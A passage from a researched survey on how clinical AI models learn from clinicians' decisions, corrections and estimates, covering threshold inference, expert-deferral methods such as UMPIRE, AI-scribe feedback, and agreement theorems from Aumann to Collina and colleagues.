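If doctors stated their probabilities, the model could infer their threshold by comparing those probabilities with their decisions. Otherwise, it can use verified outcomes. If a test that both hospitals perform on everyone shows severe infection in 40% of North's patients and 20% of South's, severity probably explains much of the difference in the doctors' decisions. If the test shows 30% at both, different thresholds are the likelier explanation. Whether a patient collapses on the ward is a less useful outcome, because an early transfer may have prevented a collapse.

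Outcomes can leave a closely related question open, namely whether hospitals differ in their patients or in their care. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove this mathematically and give an example with invented numbers. A model flags patients at two hospitals as likely to have sepsis, and 68% of flagged patients die at hospital A, compared with 77% at hospital B. Two very different accounts fit these figures:

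| | Different patients (A, B) | Different care (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Errors in the flag | 10%, 10% | None |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 68%, 77% |
| Deaths among other patients | 20%, 20% | 23%, 32% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 68%, 77% | 68%, 77% |

On the first account, sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but more of the flagged patients at hospital A don't have it. On the second, the flag is always right, and patients with sepsis are more likely to die at hospital B. Both accounts also give the same figures for how many patients each hospital flags and how many unflagged patients die. Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B makes no difference on the first account, but raises the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points on the second. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect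 the gap in death rates between the hospitals' flagged patients, but no number of patients would be enough to tell which account is correct.

Information from outside these records can help. If a separate study checked the flag against confirmed diagnoses and found it wrong 5% of the time, differences between the patients could account for at most 7.5 of the 9.6 points. The researchers also prove that two imperfect tests can determine how much these differences account for, under certain conditions. Both hospitals must give both tests to every patient, the tests must have the same error rates at each hospital, and their errors must be independent of each other and of the outcome, given the patient's condition. Sepsis must also be more common at one hospital than at the other. The two tests' combined results then give six figures, three from each hospital, which are just enough to work out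 six unknowns: how common sepsis is at each hospital, and how often each test misses it or raises a false alarm.

Testing everyone matters because selective testing causes a problem even within a single hospital. If doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, and the database stores −1 for patients without a result, the lactate column also reflects whether doctors suspected sepsis. Shahin and colleagues show that no analysis of such a column can separate the information in the lactate level from the information in the decision to measure it.

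Having several clinicians helps if patients are assigned to them almost at random, as an on-call schedule might do. Two doctors who share a ward this way will have equally sick patients on average, so if one transfers twice as many, the difference must lie with the doctors. The comparison doesn't show whether they differ in their thresholds for transfer or in how well they spot trouble, and it can't be used to estimate a threshold they share.

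A policy change works in a similar way. If a hospital opens ten intensive care beds on a Monday, the patients that week are probably much like those of the week before, so a jump in transfers suggests the threshold for transfer has fallen. Shahin and colleagues recommend randomized or protocol-driven changes in test ordering for the same reason.

A model might not need the patient's true state to choose a treatment. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the latent state except that its axes may be stretched, tilted or shifted. If expected outcomes depend linearly on the state, this is enough to estimate how well each treatment would work for a given patient. But the method needs records of outcomes as well as treatments.

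### Learning the clinician's beliefs and policy together

Another approach, Hüyük and colleagues' INTERPOLE, models the clinician explicitly. It estimates how a doctor revises her beliefs and which beliefs lead her to which actions, without assuming that her beliefs are accurate or that her actions are the best ones. In the model, each possible action has a typical belief, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose typical belief is closest to her own. The method fits T, O, the starting belief and these typical beliefs to both the test results she saw and the actions she took.

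A simulation shows why it matters to estimate these together. A simulated doctor thought that a test missed fewer sick patients than it did. After two negative results, she would typically declare a patient healthy, with about 90% confidence. A rival method first estimated the test's true accuracy and then used it to calculate how confident she should have been, which gave about 70%. Both methods reproduced her decisions, but only INTERPOLE recovered the 90%. However, the simulated doctor updated her beliefs using the same equation that INTERPOLE assumes, which real doctors may not do.

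The researchers also applied INTERPOLE to 1,737 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors decided at each six-monthly visit whether to order a brain scan. According to the fitted model, 6.5% of patients had a scan later than they should have, and 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. The study didn't record what the doctors believed, so nobody could check these figures. The method predicted the scan orders with an AUC of only 0.60, about the same as a neural network trained to copy the doctors.

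Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, present a general method, not designed for medicine, that also learns the states themselves. It groups situations by how the expert behaves in them and infers the number of groups from the data. The researchers must assume they already know how each action changes the situation. Otherwise the method could fit any change by adjusting its model of the system, and would learn nothing about the expert. In medicine, that would mean knowing how each treatment alters the course of a disease, which is often what one hopes to learn. Because the method groups by behavior, patients whom a doctor treats alike could also end up in the same group even if their risks are very different.

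INTERPOLE also assumes that the doctor's beliefs depend only on the recorded history. It can therefore describe how she interprets a record, but it can't recover what she noticed at the bedside. Inferring both her habits and her private information from her actions would raise the problem of severity and thresholds again.

### Clinicians whose policies change

Doctors also change how they decide as they gain experience, so an estimate of C can go out of date. Inverse online learning treats the doctor as the online learner and tries to infer from her past decisions and their results how she adjusted her decision-making over time.

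Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, applied the idea to liver transplants, where doctors accept or refuse each organ offered to a patient. Their model represents the decision-maker's experience as a "memory", a set of numbers that a neural network updates after each case from the patient and organ, the decision and the outcome. A second network turns the memory into weights for features of the next case, and the weighted sum, τ, is the benefit that the decision-maker expects from accepting. The chance of accepting is then

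1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − β)))

β is the expected benefit at which accepting and refusing are equally likely, and k is how sharply the decision changes around that point. The network that updates the memory doesn't receive the case about to be decided, so the memory has to represent a general policy. The updates don't have to be rational, so the model can represent, for example, someone who overreacts to a recent death.

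The data described a transplant center's policy rather than that of individual doctors. The fitted model gave great weight to the MELD score, a measure of how sick a liver patient is, when the score came into use in 2002, and less weight later. After a refusal that ended badly, the center became less likely to refuse the next offer. The method predicted decisions somewhat better than a neural network with a fixed policy (AUC of 0.82 versus 0.80).

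Since only the difference between τ and β affects the decision, a center that expects less from transplants looks much like one that demands more from them. The method can tell these centers apart only by assuming how benefits depend on the features. It also assumes that doctors always choose what they think is best for the patient, and that the data contain everything they knew. Chan and colleagues describe the result as one plausible account of the decisions, which may not be what the doctors thought.

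Researchers can partly check such inferences against known changes of policy. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük and colleagues used US records from 1995 to 2020 to estimate how much eight features counted in matching livers to patients. Two blood measures that weigh heavily in MELD gained importance after 2002. They lost some of it later in the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions that MELD doesn't measure, and regained it after a cap on such exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about these events. But bilirubin, another component of MELD, gained importance only from 2008. The researchers suggest this may be because patients had become sicker by then, so a change in the patients can look like a change in the policy.

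### When an earlier estimate makes the next one worse

Carrying a belief forward works only if the model combines it with evidence that is really new. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this on large language models, using the intensive care records of 1,000 patients who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next day, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate added.

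Adding the previous estimate increased the error in 46% of cases, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in the rest. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. Across the eight models tested, the increase ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The main model showed the same pattern when it predicted which patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

To isolate the cause, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and gave the model invented previous estimates. Raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. Some effect is reasonable, because the standard update also starts from the earlier belief, but it multiplies that belief only by evidence that has arrived since. In this study, the current data covered the past 24 hours, which at these time points meant the whole stay in intensive care. The model's earlier estimate therefore rested largely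 on evidence it was now receiving again, and counting that evidence twice may explain part of the harm.

The main model also raised its estimate by 45 points on average after strong signs of worsening breathing, but lowered it by only 26 after matching signs of improvement. Part of this difference arose because some estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained after the researchers corrected for that. On a ward, such a model might be slow to lower its estimate after a false alarm.

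Telling the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date slightly increased the average error. A stricter remedy kept the effect of the earlier estimate only when the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. This removed nearly all of the error that the earlier estimate had added, but it discarded the estimate in 94% of cases and was no more accurate on average than ignoring it.

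The models were small by 2026 standards, and the main one was barely better than guessing (AUC about 0.54), whether or not it saw its previous estimate. Stronger models might do better. OICycle benefited from its history, but it was trained to carry forward information that improved its later predictions, and its history contained evidence missing from the current episode. The language models had no such training for this task, and their earlier estimates gave them little new information.

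## Learning from the expert case by case

Asking an expert directly avoids much of the guesswork in interpreting what doctors do. But experts are busy, so the system has to choose which patients to ask about while it is still learning and its mistakes affect real patients.

### Accept, intervene or ask

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Online Decision Mediation*, turn this choice into a mathematical problem. Their running example is the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. An apprentice clinician classifies each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. A program called a mediator receives the patient's data and the apprentice's diagnosis, and does one of three things:

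1. Accept. The apprentice's diagnosis stands.
2. Intervene. The mediator proposes its own model's diagnosis instead. This has a small cost, because the apprentice has to stop and reconsider.
3. Request. A senior doctor examines the patient and makes the diagnosis. This costs more, but it gives the model a new labeled case to learn from.

Only a request teaches the model anything. If the mediator accepts or intervenes, it never finds out whether the diagnosis was right.

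If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | 1 − p(apprentice's diagnosis) |
| Intervene | 1 − p(model's diagnosis) + cost of intervening |
| Request | cost of requesting |

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the senior doctor would give that diagnosis. The objective is to keep regret low. Regret is the mediator's total cost minus that of an ideal mediator, which starts with full information about how the expert diagnoses and always takes the lowest-cost option. There is no separate training period, so a mistake on the first patient counts as much as one on the thousandth.

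The simplest mediator is greedy and always picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose intervening costs 0.1 and requesting costs 0.6. The apprentice says a patient is normal, while the model gives a 30% chance of normal and 70% of mildly impaired. The expected cost is 0.7 for accepting, 0.4 for intervening and 0.6 for requesting, so the greedy mediator intervenes. Intervening brings no feedback, so if the model is wrong about this kind of patient, the mediator may repeat the mistake with the next one.

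Programmers often handle such problems with bandit algorithms, which occasionally try other options to see what results they give. Jarrett and colleagues point out that this works badly here, because trying "accept" or "intervene" reveals nothing.

### Making informative questions cheaper

Their own method, UMPIRE, follows the greedy rule but lowers the price of a request when the answer is likely to improve the model:

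reduced price = cost of requesting × (1 − κ g(I))

I is the mutual information between the model's parameters and the expert's answer, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about those parameters. The function g converts this into an upper limit on the expected drop in the model's error rate, and the constant κ keeps the price from going below zero.

To estimate I, the program draws many versions of the model that are all plausible given the data so far, and compares their predictions:

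I ≈ H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads over more diagnoses.

In the example, the model's 70% could arise in two ways. Every version might give 70%, in which case I is zero, the penalty for a request stays at 0.6 and the mediator intervenes as before. The patient may be a borderline case, and one more answer would improve the model little. Or 70% of the versions might give a probability of 100% that the patient is mildly impaired, and the other 30% a probability of 100% that he is normal. Then I is about 0.61 and the penalty for a request falls to about 0.17, the lowest of the options. As answers accumulate, the versions' predictions converge and the penalty rises back toward 0.6.

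Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE in simulations built from six sets of data. Two were medical, covering Alzheimer's disease and lung disease in cystic fibrosis, and the others included telescope signals and a moon-landing game. They simulated the apprentice by replacing the right answer with a wrong one about half the time. UMPIRE had the lowest regret in all six. The table gives average numbers of mistakes over 2,000 Alzheimer's cases:

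| Method | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | Intervened when another choice was better | Failed to ask when apprentice and model were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 305 | 333 | 333 |
| Greedy with random requests | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

The researchers matched the frequency of the random requests to UMPIRE's after the fact, so UMPIRE's advantage over them comes from selecting better cases.

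The simulations leave out several things that would matter in a clinic. They treat missing a dementia risk as no worse than a false alarm. The model starts with almost no data, so many of its early decisions are little better than guesses, and the researchers suggest training it on existing records first. The simulations also assume that the apprentice always accepts the model's diagnosis when the mediator intervenes.

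Real people may not respond so simply. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI sometimes withheld its advice. Participants classed as experts gave correct final answers more often when it did. A mediator that sometimes withholds suggestions might change how clinicians treat the next one it gives, and UMPIRE does not account for this.

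### If the expert is wrong

In the calculation above, a request carries a fixed penalty and no risk of error, because Jarrett and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. Regret then measures how far the system's decisions are from the expert's, which equals their distance from the truth only if that assumption holds.

Suppose senior doctors tend to miss early dementia in highly educated patients, who may still do well on memory tests. An apprentice spots one such case, and the mediator asks a senior doctor, who says the patient is normal. The model learns from this answer and later intervenes when other apprentices make the same correct diagnosis. The system would still score very well on regret.

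The researchers simulated an inconsistent expert by adding random noise to the answers in an artificial dataset. UMPIRE's advantage shrank because it became harder to tell the model's ignorance from the expert's inconsistency. But random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, whereas the errors the senior doctors share in the dementia example would only make the model more confident.

Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) deals with the queue that forms when experts are busy. A large language model answers each question, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert. The system is penalized for questions left waiting, so it sends fewer when the queue is long. It gets the correct answer only when an expert reaches the question, and the experts still "always provide the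 correct answer".

Saketos and colleagues also explain how accepting answers without expert review can leave a mistaken estimate uncorrected. Suppose the language model is right 60% of the time when it reports a certain level of confidence, but the first three such answers that experts review happen to be right. A system that estimated the accuracy at 100% from those three answers might accept every later answer at that level without review, and so never get the reviews that would correct its estimate.

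Their method uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy instead. For a run of 50,000 questions, their formula gives about 1% after three correct answers out of three, and 88% after a hundred out of a hundred. If the estimate is too low, the system triggers more reviews, which raise it. They tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions whose correct answers were already known.

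In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that experts are always right. Their system can decide a case itself or consult one of several experts, whose availability and accuracy may change as shifts end or people tire. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average regret per case shrinks toward zero.

However, the system needs feedback after each case on whether its chosen answer was correct, and hospitals often lack the prompt, verified outcomes this requires. The method also has to choose at random now and then, so it can give a diagnosis that contradicts its own prediction, which is acceptable in a simulation but hard to justify with patients.

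Experts also differ in how they judge a model's advice. Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2025), in *Simulation Modeling of Clinical Decision Making for Personalized Policy Identification*, simulated a program learning individual doctors' habits from 541 assessments of diabetes risk predictions. The learned habits settled faster when they trained the program on a doctor's own assessments than on colleagues'. This is weak evidence for personalized models, because the program started with all of the doctor's assessments and then received repeats of them, so it had little left to learn.

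### Corrections that teach a model to invent things

Some products already collect expert feedback without asking for it, because clinicians edit the AI's drafts. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied data from 30,000 US patient encounters in which an AI scribe had drafted the notes from a recording of the conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes included at least one change that the model's inputs did not support.

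Many of these changes were probably correct. A clinician might add a blood result that she had seen on another screen, for example. Information that the model can't see can still help train a risk model, which can learn from the clinicians' judgments the average risk for patients with similar records. But it can harm a model that writes notes, because that model has to produce particular words and numbers. If clinicians often add blood results that it has no access to, it may learn to make up plausible ones.

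Jeong and colleagues tested this on 5,821 hospital stays from a public database. Three small language models drafted summaries of the stays, and a stronger model simulated clinicians' edits, guided by the summaries that clinicians had actually written. Training the small models on the edited drafts made their summaries more like the clinicians' but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers first removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and produced much less unsupported content.

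Another way to screen corrections is to check whether they are consistent. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that tries to write a small program that reproduces experts' corrected values. When there are at least six distinct values, the system sets aside 30% of them, writes the program from the rest, and keeps it only if it matches at least 90% of the values in each group. This check could catch careless slips, but not a mistake that an expert makes every time. The experiment did not test it on either kind of error, because it used reference answers in place of experts' corrections.

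Some bad corrections will probably get through any filter. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore argues that updates should be small and reversible, and that a separate, fixed monitor should determine when to undo one.

### Teaching the people who label the data

A system might also improve the experts' answers by teaching the experts. Cha's *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on this at KAIST, a South Korean university. In the experiment, 127 doctors who were not radiologists labeled chest X-rays for a simple image classifier. Sixty-two sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal, and 65 had the harder task of telling pneumonia from edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

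Each doctor completed four rounds, and each round had three parts:

1. The doctor judged a set of test images, which measured the doctor's own accuracy.
2. The doctor studied seven images from the classifier's training data for 12 seconds each. Doctors in the learning group saw the correct labels, while those in the control group saw only the images.
3. The doctor labeled 30 new images, and the classifier trained again from scratch with these labels added.

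The learning and control groups started out about equal. By the fourth round, the learning group was ahead, and so were the classifiers that its members had trained. The table gives these differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Task | Doctors | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Edema or pneumonia | 1.01 | 1.02 |

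By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. These are impressive gains from at most 28 labeled images per doctor.

Cha calls this a "knowledge augmentation effect" and argues that the doctors learned only from data the classifier already had, so any further gain must come from the human ability to generalize from a few examples. But the doctors also had years of medical training, which the classifier lacked, and the labeled examples may have shown them how to apply it to this task. When Cha replaced the doctors with neural networks that simulated them, the classifiers gained little. Both explanations fit this result, because the networks had neither medical training nor the human ability to generalize.

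The experiment didn't test whether the gains would survive a wrong model. The doctors in the learning group saw the correct labels, never the classifier's predictions. Suppose they had seen its predictions, and it had wrongly learned to call any blurry image edema. Some doctors might have noticed that this made no sense. Others might have applied the rule to the next 30 images, and the classifier would then have relearned its mistake from their labels. The results support showing correct examples to the people who label data, but they are no evidence that a model's predictions would work as well.

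### A network shaped by one neurosurgeon

*A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a model and physicians would improve each other's knowledge over time. As a first step, the study compares the two only once, in patients whose cancer had spread to the brain and who received Gamma Knife radiosurgery, which focuses radiation on the tumors.

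The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link related factors, such as the patient's general fitness and survival time. Each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. An algorithm produced the first version of the diagram from data. An expert neurosurgeon then adjusted it to fit clinical reality, and four other physicians checked it. The data therefore helped shape the structure, although the paper describes it as "purely knowledge-driven".

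The researchers trained the network on 1,390 patients and used it to predict how many months each of another 350 would survive. Six other neurosurgeons, with 6 to 25 years of experience, made predictions for the same 350 patients. They all worked from the same clinical information, had not treated the patients and did not know how long they had lived. The researchers also tested several standard machine learning methods, of which the random forest, which averages many simple decision trees, had the lowest RMSE:

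| | RMSE (months) | Mean absolute error (months) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 14.90 | 8.96 | −0.231 |
| Six physicians | 12.95 to 14.36 | 7.17 to 10.64 | −0.143 to 0.070 |
| Random forest | 10.84 | 6.74 | 0.256 |

RMSE, or root-mean-square error, gives extra weight to large misses. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every patient the group's average. The random forest's figures come from repeated splits of the data rather than from the same 350 patients, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

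The network had a higher RMSE than all six physicians and a higher mean absolute error than five of them, so the paper's claim that its performance falls within the physicians' range holds only for the mean absolute error. The figures also imply that predicting the average survival time for every one of the 350 patients would have given an RMSE of about 13.4 months, which is better than the network's 14.90. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the random forest was more accurate, but argue that the network is valuable because physicians can follow how it reaches its predictions.

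Their main finding is that the network and the physicians failed on the same patients, those who lived unexpectedly long. They conclude that the same limits of current clinical knowledge constrain both. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if survival were hard to predict from the available factors. Half of the patients lived no more than about seven months, while a few lived far longer. If one forecaster predicted 8 months for every patient and another predicted 10, both would be wrong by more than four years about a patient who lived five years, even though neither had reasoned about that patient.

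The size of the errors also suggests that the predictions stayed too close to the middle of the range. The paper says the physicians tended to underestimate survival, but their average errors ranged from 161% to 504% of the actual survival time. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so they must have greatly overestimated survival for some patients, presumably those who died soon after treatment.

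A better test of shared reasoning would compare patients who lived equally long to see whether the network and the physicians still made similar errors. Checking whether the random forest misjudged the same patients would also help. The study included only patients who had died, so it may have left out some of the longest survivors.

Uchiyama and colleagues envision a cloud system that connects hospitals and keeps relearning from new patients and new expert knowledge. Discrepancies between human and model predictions would guide how "shared knowledge structures" evolve. The researchers left online updating for future work. They trained the network once, and neither side revised its predictions in light of the other's.

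The results also point to a difficulty with the proposal. If the network and the physicians both predict that a patient will die within a year and she lives for five, comparing their predictions may not reveal the error, but comparing either prediction with her actual survival would. The paper also suggests using discrepancies between predicted and actual survival, which seem more promising for the cases it identifies as most important.

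### Few systems in use

Very few systems that learn from clinicians seem to have reached patients. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, looked for studies in which experts give feedback to medical AI after deployment. Its search found 3,466 records, but only 15 studies met its criteria. In ten, clinicians could review or override the model's output, but the model did not change. The other five used feedback to retrain the model.

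Hospitals have tried retraining even less than this small number suggests. One of the five retraining studies describes a prototype that its developers tested on synthetic data and a kidney cancer dataset. In another, clinicians checked the model while it was still in development. The review found a lack of rigorous prospective studies of such systems in real clinics. Its search ended in June 2025 and required phrases such as "human in the loop" or "explainable AI", so it may have missed newer work and systems described in other terms. Companies may also retrain their products on clinicians' corrections without publishing the results.

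The review itself favors leaving the model fixed and letting clinicians adjust its inputs, its outputs or settings such as the threshold for an alert. This avoids having to check a new version after each round of retraining, and a clinician's mistake can't alter the model. But if a doctor corrects a risk estimate for one patient, the model will make the same error with the next similar patient, and someone will have to correct it again.

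## What shared knowledge is, and when two parties reach it

Suppose a hospital retrains its model on clinicians' corrections, and after a year the model and the doctors give nearly the same risk estimate for almost every patient. They may agree because each has learned from the other, because the model has learned to copy the doctors, or because the doctors have got used to repeating the model. Since the 1970s, economists and computer scientists have studied when two parties who exchange estimates will come to agree, and when the estimate they agree on is good. Nearly all their results are theorems, and the rest are a few recent experiments on software.

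### Answers, reasons and evidence

If 20% of patients like the man with pneumonia deteriorate, his starting odds of deteriorating are 0.25. The model might multiply those odds by 6 based on his breathing rate and blood tests, and the doctor might do the same based on what she sees at the bedside. Both would then put his risk at 60%. But if the two bodies of evidence are independent given his condition, together they multiply the odds by 36, to 9, which makes his risk 90%. The matching estimates were both reasonable, but 30 points too low.

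If the doctor's 60% also comes from the breathing rate and the blood tests, she and the model have the same reasons. Her opinion then adds nothing to the model's, and 60% remains the right figure. A record of only the two numbers would look the same whether their reasons were the same or different.

Common knowledge concerns what each party knows about the other's estimate. When two doctors read their estimates out to each other on a ward round, the estimates become common knowledge. Each doctor knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If one doctor only glances at her colleague's notes, she knows his estimate, but he doesn't know that she does.

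The doctor and the model have pooled their information if she enters her bedside findings in the record and can make full use of the model's information. Both could then arrive at 90%. Pooling is rarely practical, because much of what she notices is hard to write down, and she can't weigh hundreds of readings as the model does.

Shared knowledge is agreement on an estimate that is correct and draws on what each party knew. The theorems concern how close two parties can get to shared knowledge by exchanging only their estimates.

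### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must have the same estimate if three premises hold:

1. Common prior. Before seeing any evidence about the patient, both would have given the same probability to every possible combination of condition and findings.
2. Bayesian reasoning. Each person revises that prior correctly in light of his or her own information.
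3. Common knowledge. The resulting estimates are common knowledge between them.

The two people may have seen quite different evidence, and neither has to disclose it.

The proof is an averaging argument. If the estimates are common knowledge, there is a set of possible cases within which one doctor would estimate, say, 60% whatever she observed. The overall rate in that set is an average of these 60% estimates, so it must also be 60%. If her colleague would estimate 40% throughout the same set, the rate would also have to be 40%, which is a contradiction.

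Two people can know each other's estimates and still lack shared knowledge of them. In a clinical version of Aumann's example, there are four equally common types of patient, A, B, C and D, and only A and D have an infection. A radiologist can tell whether a patient is one of A and B or one of C and D. A ward doctor can tell only whether the patient is type D. For a type A patient, the radiologist estimates a 50% chance of infection and the ward doctor 33%. Each can work out the other's figure, yet they disagree. The ward doctor can't be sure that the radiologist knows the ward doctor's figure, because the patient might be type C, and then the radiologist wouldn't know whether that figure was 33% or 100%.

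Now suppose the ward doctor says "33%" aloud. The radiologist already knew her estimate, so his stays at 50%. If the patient had been type C, he would have learned that the patient was not type D, and his estimate would have dropped to zero. So when he repeats 50%, the ward doctor can rule out type C and moves to 50% as well.

### Exchanging estimates

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two parties share a prior and each has a finite number of possible observations. But for any number n, there is a case in which both parties repeat their conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps, as if deadlocked, and agree only at step n.

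In simple cases, the two parties agree quickly. In the earlier example of the man with pneumonia, the model estimated 43% from the record, and the doctor would estimate 33% from the bedside finding alone. If she knows the starting point was 20%, she can work out from the model's 43% that the record tripled the odds. She can then double them for her own finding and answer 60%. A program could work backward from her 60% in the same way. The right answer is higher than either party's separate estimate, whereas averaging the two would have given 38%.

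In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long such conversations might have to last. He proved that two parties will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

1 / (δε²)

For agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the limit is around a thousand messages. This is a worst case, and it does not depend on how many facts each party has. Each message can be as short as two bits.

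Aaronson also points out how unlike ordinary conversation this is. If one doctor puts a risk at 5% and her colleague then says 90%, most people would expect her to move to perhaps 10% or 15%. Under the theorem's premises, the colleague should expect her new estimate to be 90% on average, because his figure already accounts for everything he knows, including her estimate of 5%.

His theorem concerns only whether the parties agree. Two parties who ignored their evidence and always answered 50% would agree before exchanging any messages.

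### Whether a clinician and a model meet the premises

A model gets its starting probabilities from the records used to train it, and a doctor gets hers from textbooks, teachers and the patients she remembers, so they are unlikely to share a prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. But Aumann observes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies parties who start with different priors and must first construct a common one. It finds that in the worst case this takes a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states of the world.

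Neither party can do exact Bayesian reasoning. Even if each of the 97 inputs to eCARTv5 were only a yes or no, there would be about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible combinations, and a full prior assigns a probability to each. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians, but the time required grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls the procedure impractical.

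A doctor also needs some idea of how much evidence is behind the model's number. Aumann illustrates this with two people who privately toss the same coin, whose bias is unknown. One gets three heads and a tail, and the other gets three tails and a head. They put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3, but someone who had tossed the coin once and got heads would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. In the theorem, the common prior also gives probabilities for how many tosses each person made. A doctor who reads "43%" on a screen often can't tell whether it is based on two days of detailed readings or a record full of gaps.

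Finally, the theorem requires the parties to exchange estimates, and clinicians seldom state theirs. A hospital could ask a doctor for hers, but *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that agreement protocols assume both parties hold probabilistic beliefs and communicate them as numbers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) notes that the protocols also assume the parties state their true beliefs. A doctor who exaggerates a patient's risk to secure a bed in intensive care breaks this second assumption, possibly for good reasons.

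### Agreement between imperfect reasoners

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the first two premises with a condition on the parties' track records. For each patient, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The model receives the record, and the doctor makes her own observations.
2. The model gives a probability.
3. The doctor responds with her own probability, having seen the model's.
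4. The model gives a revised probability, and the two continue to alternate until one estimate is within ε of the one just before it.
5. Both learn the true outcome, and the next patient arrives.

The condition is conversation calibration. Consider all the patients for whom the model estimated a 40% risk of deterioration and the doctor then answered 60%. Her answers are conversation-calibrated if 60% of these patients deteriorate, and if her estimate also matches the share who deteriorate for every other pair of estimates in every round. The model must meet the same condition with respect to the doctor's latest estimate. The definition groups the other party's estimates into ranges and allows a small error.

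Conversation calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a doctor ignores the model, and 60% of all the patients she gives a 60% risk of deteriorating do deteriorate. Suppose also that, among these patients, 80% of those the model put at 80% deteriorate, and 40% of those it put at 40%. She is calibrated overall but not conversation-calibrated, because she ignored useful information in the model's estimate.

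The condition also explains why accuracy improves. Suppose there are 100 patients for whom the model gave 40% and the doctor answered 60%, and that 60 of them deteriorate. With outcomes scored as 1 or 0, the average squared error is 0.28 for the model's estimate and 0.24 for the doctor's. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two estimates, 0.2. Any disagreement larger than ε therefore reduces the squared error for those patients by at least ε². As long as more than a fraction δ of all patients still have unresolved disagreements, each round lowers the average error by at least about δε². The error can't fall below zero, so the disagreements have to run out. Once the parties have seen enough patients, all but a fraction δ of conversations end within

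2 / (δε²)

rounds. This is of the same order as Aaronson's limit, but it requires neither a common prior nor perfect reasoning.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. Agreement within 20 points for 80% of patients could take up to 250 rounds. The number of patients sufficient to guarantee this grows as 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about two million in this example, up to a constant factor. Real conversations might be much shorter, and long ones bring larger gains in accuracy, but the theorem doesn't show that three or four rounds on a ward would be enough.

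Collina and colleagues also provide an algorithm that turns any model into one that stays approximately conversation-calibrated, whatever the doctor does, but there is no comparable method for the doctor. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would be conversation-calibrated automatically, but a doctor who routinely averages her own estimate with the model's generally would not be. For example, if the model correctly gives 43% and a doctor with no additional information answers 36.5% after averaging, 43% of those patients will still deteriorate.

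In another version, the parties exchange recommended treatments, which is probably easier for doctors than stating probabilities. The conversation ends when each party rates the other's recommendation as at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most patients, this takes at most about 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 when δ and ε are both 0.1, regardless of the number of possible outcomes.

### If the outcome is only an opinion

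The protocol assumes that both parties learn each patient's true outcome before they discuss the next patient, which a busy ward can rarely arrange.

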